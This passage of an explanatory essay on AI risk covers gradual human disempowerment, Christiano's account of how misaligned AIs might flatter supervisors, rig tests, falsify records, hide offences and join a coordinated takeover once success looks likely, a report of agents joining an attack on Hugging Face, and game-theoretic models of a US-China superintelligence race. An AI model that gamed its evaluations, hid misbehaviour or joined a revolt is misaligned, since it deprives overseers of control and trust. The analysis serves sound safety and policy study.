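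This reply is persuasive about ordinary citizens, but less so about the people who write the rules. A president who saw that the state's AIs no longer obeyed him could try to have them retrained to obey him personally. That would be a dangerous attempt to concentrate power, and courts and citizens might resist it. So humans would not obviously all lose out to institutions that served nobody. That would depend partly on who could change the AIs' instructions.

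Another participant argued that letting people think before deciding would be far too slow. If AIs could simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waited a week for its directors would lose to one that didn't. Greenblatt answered that the directors could let AIs make every decision and still spend the profits themselves. The participant then imagined two groups. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will probably be A, and A's humans may have lost control by then.

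Greenblatt replied that if B's AI were loyal, it could compete just as hard and let the humans decide later how to use what it won. B would lose almost nothing by keeping its humans alive and in charge, and would win nearly half the time. B's chances would be worse if it first had to make its AI loyal. Suppose B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with equal probability, and then pauses for a month to work on alignment. It wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, B wins and stays in control one time in six.

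The two sides partly disagree about whether keeping AIs loyal requires a one-time sacrifice or a continuing one. A group that gives up 10% of its resources once still has 90% as much as an otherwise equal rival. But if staying in control cuts its growth from 25% a year to 20%, it will have about 66% as much as its rival after ten years and 13% after fifty. Greenblatt expects something closer to a one-time sacrifice, because loyal AIs could help make their successors loyal. The other participant expects people to face repeated choices between a safer option and a faster one, and many to choose the faster one.

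Loyal AIs might also follow their users' worst habits. One commenter suggested that an AI that gives people what they ask for won't make them wiser. If half of a country's officials ask their AIs how to contain a new disease and the other half ask how to follow the existing rules without embarrassment, the rules may still prevent testing. An AI that steered the second half towards better questions might help, but it would be influencing them in ways they hadn't asked for. Another author accepted that cooperation might solve the problem if it were easy, but worried that it would be difficult.

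*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is much more pessimistic. It treats the loss of human control as the default, even if AIs serve their users and developers, and treats people as unlikely to survive it for long. The forum discussion doesn't support such confidence. One commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods. Nobody gave a fully convincing account of how loyal AIs, rich owners and ambitious politicians would all fail to prevent such an outcome.

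The argument is stronger if the AIs are only partly loyal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival regions, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the leading companies' systems for customers. The AIs don't try to seize power, but they flatter people and spend some resources on their own projects. Companies that tolerate this grow faster, and their customers come to think this behavior is fine. People who want truthful AIs can still buy them, but they become a shrinking minority that others regard as snobbish. Each year, a larger share of the economy goes to things that no human values.

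All humans could lose power without a seizure if AIs stayed partly loyal for long enough, but it isn't clear that they would. Millions of AIs loyal enough to work honestly on alignment might solve the problem, while AIs disloyal enough to sabotage the work would pose the danger of an ordinary AI takeover. AIs might do neither, perhaps because they worked only for good ratings and had found ways to get them without solving anything, but this case still depends on misaligned AI. If AIs were fully loyal, the more likely result is that the people who control them would keep power and everyone else would rely on their generosity.

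### How would weaker institutions help an AI seize power?

An owner who expects to remain in the small elite also has to consider what would happen if some of the AIs turned out to be disloyal. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* said that he cares about gradual losses partly because they make a takeover more likely. Suppose a company's AI starts diverting profits to its own projects. Today the shareholders could sue, a judge could order the company to stop, a bank could freeze its accounts and the police could enter its offices. If AIs did the work of the judge, the bank and the police, the shareholders could win only if those AIs took their side. Using a different AI for each job would help, but if the AIs were copies of one model, they might all fail the shareholders for the same reason.

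*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which, before anything terrible happens, AIs already design and run factories and data centres, write most software, handle complicated lawsuits, make most financial trades and would fight any war. People use other AIs to understand what is going on. Christiano doesn't think this is necessarily bad, and in his hopeful scenarios good AIs keep bad ones in check. But he thinks that if all the AIs wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

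AIs might come to want this because of how people train them. If nobody understands how an AI runs a warehouse, its owners can only look at the results and reward the ones they like. The AI might then learn to make the results look better to people. It could start by flattering its supervisors, then rig the tests of its software, and later falsify records or tamper with investigators' computers. In the most extreme case, it would control everything people could measure.

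Punishing an AI for small offences might only teach it to hide them. Christiano thinks researchers can't yet tell whether this would happen, and he expects laboratory experiments to give some warning if the danger is real. When an audience member asked whether AIs might first take over a single country, such as North Korea, he replied that small failures could be useful evidence, but warned that training AIs never to repeat them might teach them to wait for a bigger opportunity.

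One disloyal AI would usually achieve little, because others would stop it or warn people. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, in which each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. Suppose joining a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, joining a failed one is worth -50, and staying out is worth 0. The AI should join if it thinks the chance of success is above one in three. While people still run much of the police force and the power grid, a few rebellious AIs might raise that chance from 1% to 2%. Once AIs run almost everything, the same few might raise it from 20% to 40%, and many others would then have a reason to join.

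A society's AIs could therefore go from obedience to revolt quickly, even though people had handed over its institutions slowly. The AIs might have behaved perfectly until then because an earlier revolt would have failed. Christiano described his conclusions as speculative and put the chance of outcomes like these at "tens of percent". Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is some evidence that AIs can follow one another into forbidden behaviour, but not that they would join a revolt.

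People might not notice how much control they had already lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human authority over military systems could shrink in steps too small to detect, and that researchers lack a formal definition of the problem. It suggests tracking human influence over time, as economists track slow economic changes. An army might pass every inspection because an officer still approves each strike, even if the officer has only two seconds to decide and has never refused one.

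Christiano thinks war is one of the shocks that could set off an AI revolt. It would make strange behaviour harder to notice and give people less time to respond. Generals would also have good reasons to let AIs act without waiting for permission, since the enemy's AIs might not be waiting either.

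## Does racing pay for a state that may lose control of the AI?

A government has a reason to hurry if it fears that its rival will build a superintelligence, but hurrying makes it more likely that neither government will control the AI. Whether racing is still worthwhile depends on how the government compares four outcomes: ruling alone, holding back together with its rival, living under the rival, and living under an AI. The evidence consists of simple mathematical models and public statements by officials and executives.

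### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a country with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it, and that the survival of the free world depended on beating China. He also thought racing could make AI safer, because a country two years ahead of its rival could spend one of those years on alignment and still win, then negotiate worldwide safety rules from a position of strength.

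*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) is possible soon. The second is that AGI would give a decisive advantage to a state that controlled it while its competitors had none. The third is that a rival with that advantage would be a grave threat, and the fourth is that the rival is already racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing also argue that faster progress would bring cures and wealth sooner, and that alignment researchers need advanced AIs to study, so slowing AI down would slow their work too.

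Speed might also shorten a dangerous period. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long wait before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid development leads companies to cut corners.

American officials have often described AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

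### Would the winner control what it had won?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is what makes the race dangerous. An AI able to defeat every rival army could presumably defeat its owner's army too. The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could copy slow progress or attack before it was complete. But a sudden jump in ability would leave the owner little time to learn how to control the AI.

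This argument doesn't show that the owner would lose control of the AI, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is. Most armies, for example, could overthrow their governments but don't. But the argument undermines any claim that the AI would bring an enormous advantage and little danger, because both depend on the same abilities.

The rival might also go to war before anyone won the race. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of this. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to hurry. The state might keep its project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to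 spare for safety, and Aschenbrenner's comfortable lead would be gone. Good security would stop spies from stealing the AI and erasing the lead, but a rival that couldn't steal the AI would have more reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AIs rapidly improving themselves.

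Winning the race could also destroy what the state was trying to protect. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory might end American democracy, because the few people in charge of the AI could use it to stage a coup.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of an obedient AI, preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AIs. These rest largely on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. If each had only a 5% chance of happening and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23%.

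Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety still has some appeal, because a state with no lead has even less time for that work. But the plan depends on a government that wants to slow down while it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would want to, because it has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would share human aims.

### A race with invented numbers

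Suppose two equally capable states each decide whether to race to build a superintelligence. Sole control of it is worth 100 to a state, mutual restraint 60, control by its rival 10 and an AI takeover 0. If both race and the AI stays under control, each state has an even chance of winning, so the race is worth an average of 55 to each. If there is a 40% risk that the AI takes over, that value falls to 0.6 × 55 = 33.

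| Risk if one state builds | Risk if both race | Building alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back while the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 60 | 33 | 8 |
| 50% | 60% | 50 | 60 | 22 | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | 50 | 60 | 5.5 | 5 |

With risks of 20% and 40%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other holds back (80 against 60) or races (33 against 8). So both race and get 33 each, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

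If the risks rise to 50% and 60%, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should now hold back too, because building alone is worth only 50. But if it expects its rival to race, it should race, because racing is then worth 22 and holding back only 5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone.

Racing against a rival that races can be better than holding back, even when the risk of losing control of the AI is very high. In this example, with a 90% risk, racing is worth 5.5 and holding back is worth 5. Holding back is the better reply only if the risk in a race exceeds about 91%.

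Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Countries are more likely to race when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, and although cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are greater, they may still race. The basic model assumes that exactly one country will build AGI whatever happens and that each country chooses only how much care to take, so it can't show whether two countries might do better by building nothing.

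### How much would a state have to trust its rival?

When restraint and racing are both stable, game theorists call the game a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after a hare gets nothing. Both prefer the stag, so neither has a reason to cheat unless he doubts that the other will cooperate.

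Katzke and Futerman call this position a "trust dilemma" and think states racing for superintelligence would be in it. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

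How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on how much it would lose by holding back alone, as well as on how bad a race would be. With the earlier risks of 50% and 60%, it needs to be about 63% confident, even though restraint is worth nearly three times as much as a race. It gains only 10 by holding back with its rival instead of building alone, but loses 17 if it holds back and the rival doesn't. If the risk in a race is 90%, it needs only about 5% confidence, because holding back while its rival builds leaves it hardly worse off than racing.

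A state can also affect what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize this because a race lasts years and each side can watch the other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if the rival has an 80% chance of copying the state's choice, restraint is worth 49.6 on average and racing 42.4. Restraint is then the better choice, even though racing would be the better reply to any choice the rival had already made and couldn't change.

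*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost equally capable. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause and make its AI safe, while the other sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the leader's pause could give the other state a reason to hurry. In the model, states have more reason to pause if they doubt whether anyone can win the race.

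### The "suicide region"

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a race in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. It calls this the "suicide region". Nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might take that risk if the prize was world supremacy and an explosion in its rival's laboratory would be just as deadly.

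The mathematics behind the idea is in Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of building the AI, *D* the harm that a catastrophe would do to each state, and *π* the chance that the AI stays under control. If the winner takes everything, the state that launches first can expect

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the state that waits while its rival launches can expect

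−(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Launching first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, let *V* be 100, *I* 6, *D* 300 and *π* 60%. Launching first is worth −66, and waiting for the rival to launch is worth −120. Each state would rather that nobody launched, but it loses less by launching than by letting its rival do so. With the same *I*, *D* and *π*, a state will launch at a loss for any prize worth between 10 and 210. If the harm from a catastrophe doubles, the range becomes 10 to 410. A greater danger therefore doesn't stop the race, and states will race at a loss for larger prizes too.

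Waiting doesn't give a state the safety in Tan's race that it does under nuclear deterrence. Under deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as it can retaliate, so more destructive weapons give it more reason to wait.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the race is already under way and the rival will launch even if the other state waits. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0, so neither state should launch for a payoff of −66. The model is therefore a strong argument about how to respond to a rival who won't stop, but a much weaker one about whether states have to start racing.

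The catastrophe also stops cancelling out if waiting makes the AI safer, so a large enough catastrophe can deter a state from launching first. Suppose the rival would launch a year later, and the extra year of research would raise the chance of keeping control from 60% to 70%. Waiting is then worth −90 instead of −120, and it would be better than launching first if *D* were above 540.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has the opposite incentive. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping control and its rival only 50%, it has an extra reason to launch first, worth 0.1 × *D*. The more such a state fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, though at most one of them can be right that his own company is the safest.

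### What if leaders fear defeat more than an AI takeover?

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either Chinese dominance or an AI takeover. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance.

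Many citizens might disagree. If Chinese developers were also 90% likely to keep control, holding back would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 2%. Someone who expected a tolerable life under Chinese dominance but death under an AI would want the government to wait. The physicist Arthur Compton took this position when people discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity.

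Leaders might care mainly about relative gain. Suppose a leader looks only at the difference between his state's score and its rival's. In the earlier game, he then values sole control at 90 and his rival's control at −90. Mutual restraint and an AI takeover are both worth 0 to him, because neither state ends up ahead. He should therefore race whatever his rival does, unless losing control to the AI is certain. Few leaders would put it so bluntly, but Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

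The earlier game may also overstate the value of racing, because it treats an AI takeover as only slightly worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allow for a takeover that harms a state far more than supremacy would benefit it. If a takeover is worth −200 instead of 0, the prisoner's dilemma disappears, even with the original risks of 20% and 40%, and each state does better to hold back whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 60 and racing is worth 40. If the rival races, holding back is worth −32 and racing is worth −47.

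Tan seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues about whether a worse catastrophe deters states, but they make different assumptions about how racing affects the danger. In Tan's model, a state that gives way faces the same danger as one that launches. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses makes its own AI completely safe, while one that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the risk in the −200 example were 20% however many states raced, a state with a racing rival would again do better by racing, with an expected payoff of 4 rather than −32. Whether a worse catastrophe deters states therefore depends on how much a second competitor adds to the danger, which neither model establishes.

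Anyone who thinks the risk is very small can still make a case for racing. Suppose a state values sole control of a superintelligence at 100 and restraint at 60. If building one alone carries a 15% risk of losing control, the state should hold back only if it values an AI takeover below about −167. At a 1% risk, that threshold falls to −3,900. Extinction might well be that bad, but a leader who expected an AI to leave people alive and comfortable could reasonably consider a takeover much less bad.

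Roussel and colleagues base their 15% loosely on surveys of researchers, which can't measure a risk that nobody has faced. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building it before then. That suggests many voters see more danger than a racing government does, although they risk nothing by answering a poll.

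### Could either state check that the other had stopped?

A state that wants to hold back still has to know whether its rival is holding back too. Inspections often fail because they reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns what weapons it does have. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and a state could keep these separate from the computers its army uses.

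Relying on inspections to enforce a ban on superintelligence seems too optimistic for 2026. The companies that sell chatbots and coding tools are also trying to build superintelligence, often with the same chips and staff, so an inspector would have trouble separating the forbidden work from the permitted work. Better algorithms could make inspection harder still. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspections might therefore restrain states for some years, but not permanently.

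Inspections could also speed up the end of the race. Tan argues that a state would relax if inspectors showed that its rival was far from launching, but might launch an unsafe AI if they showed that the rival was nearly ready. He recommends removing this temptation by promising the loser a share of the winnings. With the numbers used for the suicide region, that share would have to be about 49% before the states waited as long as would be best for them jointly. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to hand over the share. The losing state would then be in much the same position as a person who had helped an AI take power and was waiting for a reward.

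In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that is close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. In the prisoner's dilemma above, building alone is worth 80. If the rival had an even chance of wrecking the project and leaving the builder with 30, the expected value of building alone would fall to 55, and restraint would become stable.

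The rival would have to notice in time, though, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war everyone wanted to avoid. A state might also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Mutual sabotage could discourage an open race between two cautious governments, but relying on it for long would be dangerous.

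### Where governments and companies stood in autumn 2026

The American government still wanted to win. In September 2026 Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and had allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build one.

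Judging by China's public statements and behaviour, Rendall and colleagues doubt that it was racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that Americans created and promoted nearly all of the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Some of these Americans work for technology companies that benefit from the story. But China's companies were ambitious. In 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's plan doesn't show that the government had one, though outsiders couldn't tell a secret state project from no project. If China wasn't racing, an American rush to superintelligence might give it a reason to start.

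The heads of the American companies disagreed. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted policies to speed up American innovation and slow rival countries. Amodei had argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace, and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too. Neither promise stops a company from building more powerful AIs.

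Later that month, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. The two governments also planned a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. These modest steps limit nobody's research, but talks could make each side somewhat more confident that the other would hold back.

The two countries might also share methods for keeping AIs under control. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each country would benefit, because an AI that escaped from one could threaten both. But safer AI would also make winning more attractive. If shared research cut the risks in the earlier game from 50% and 60% to 20% and 40%, a race would become less deadly, and two states that had been holding back would each have a reason to start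 one. They would need to agree on limits before the research succeeded, while both still had good reason to fear winning.
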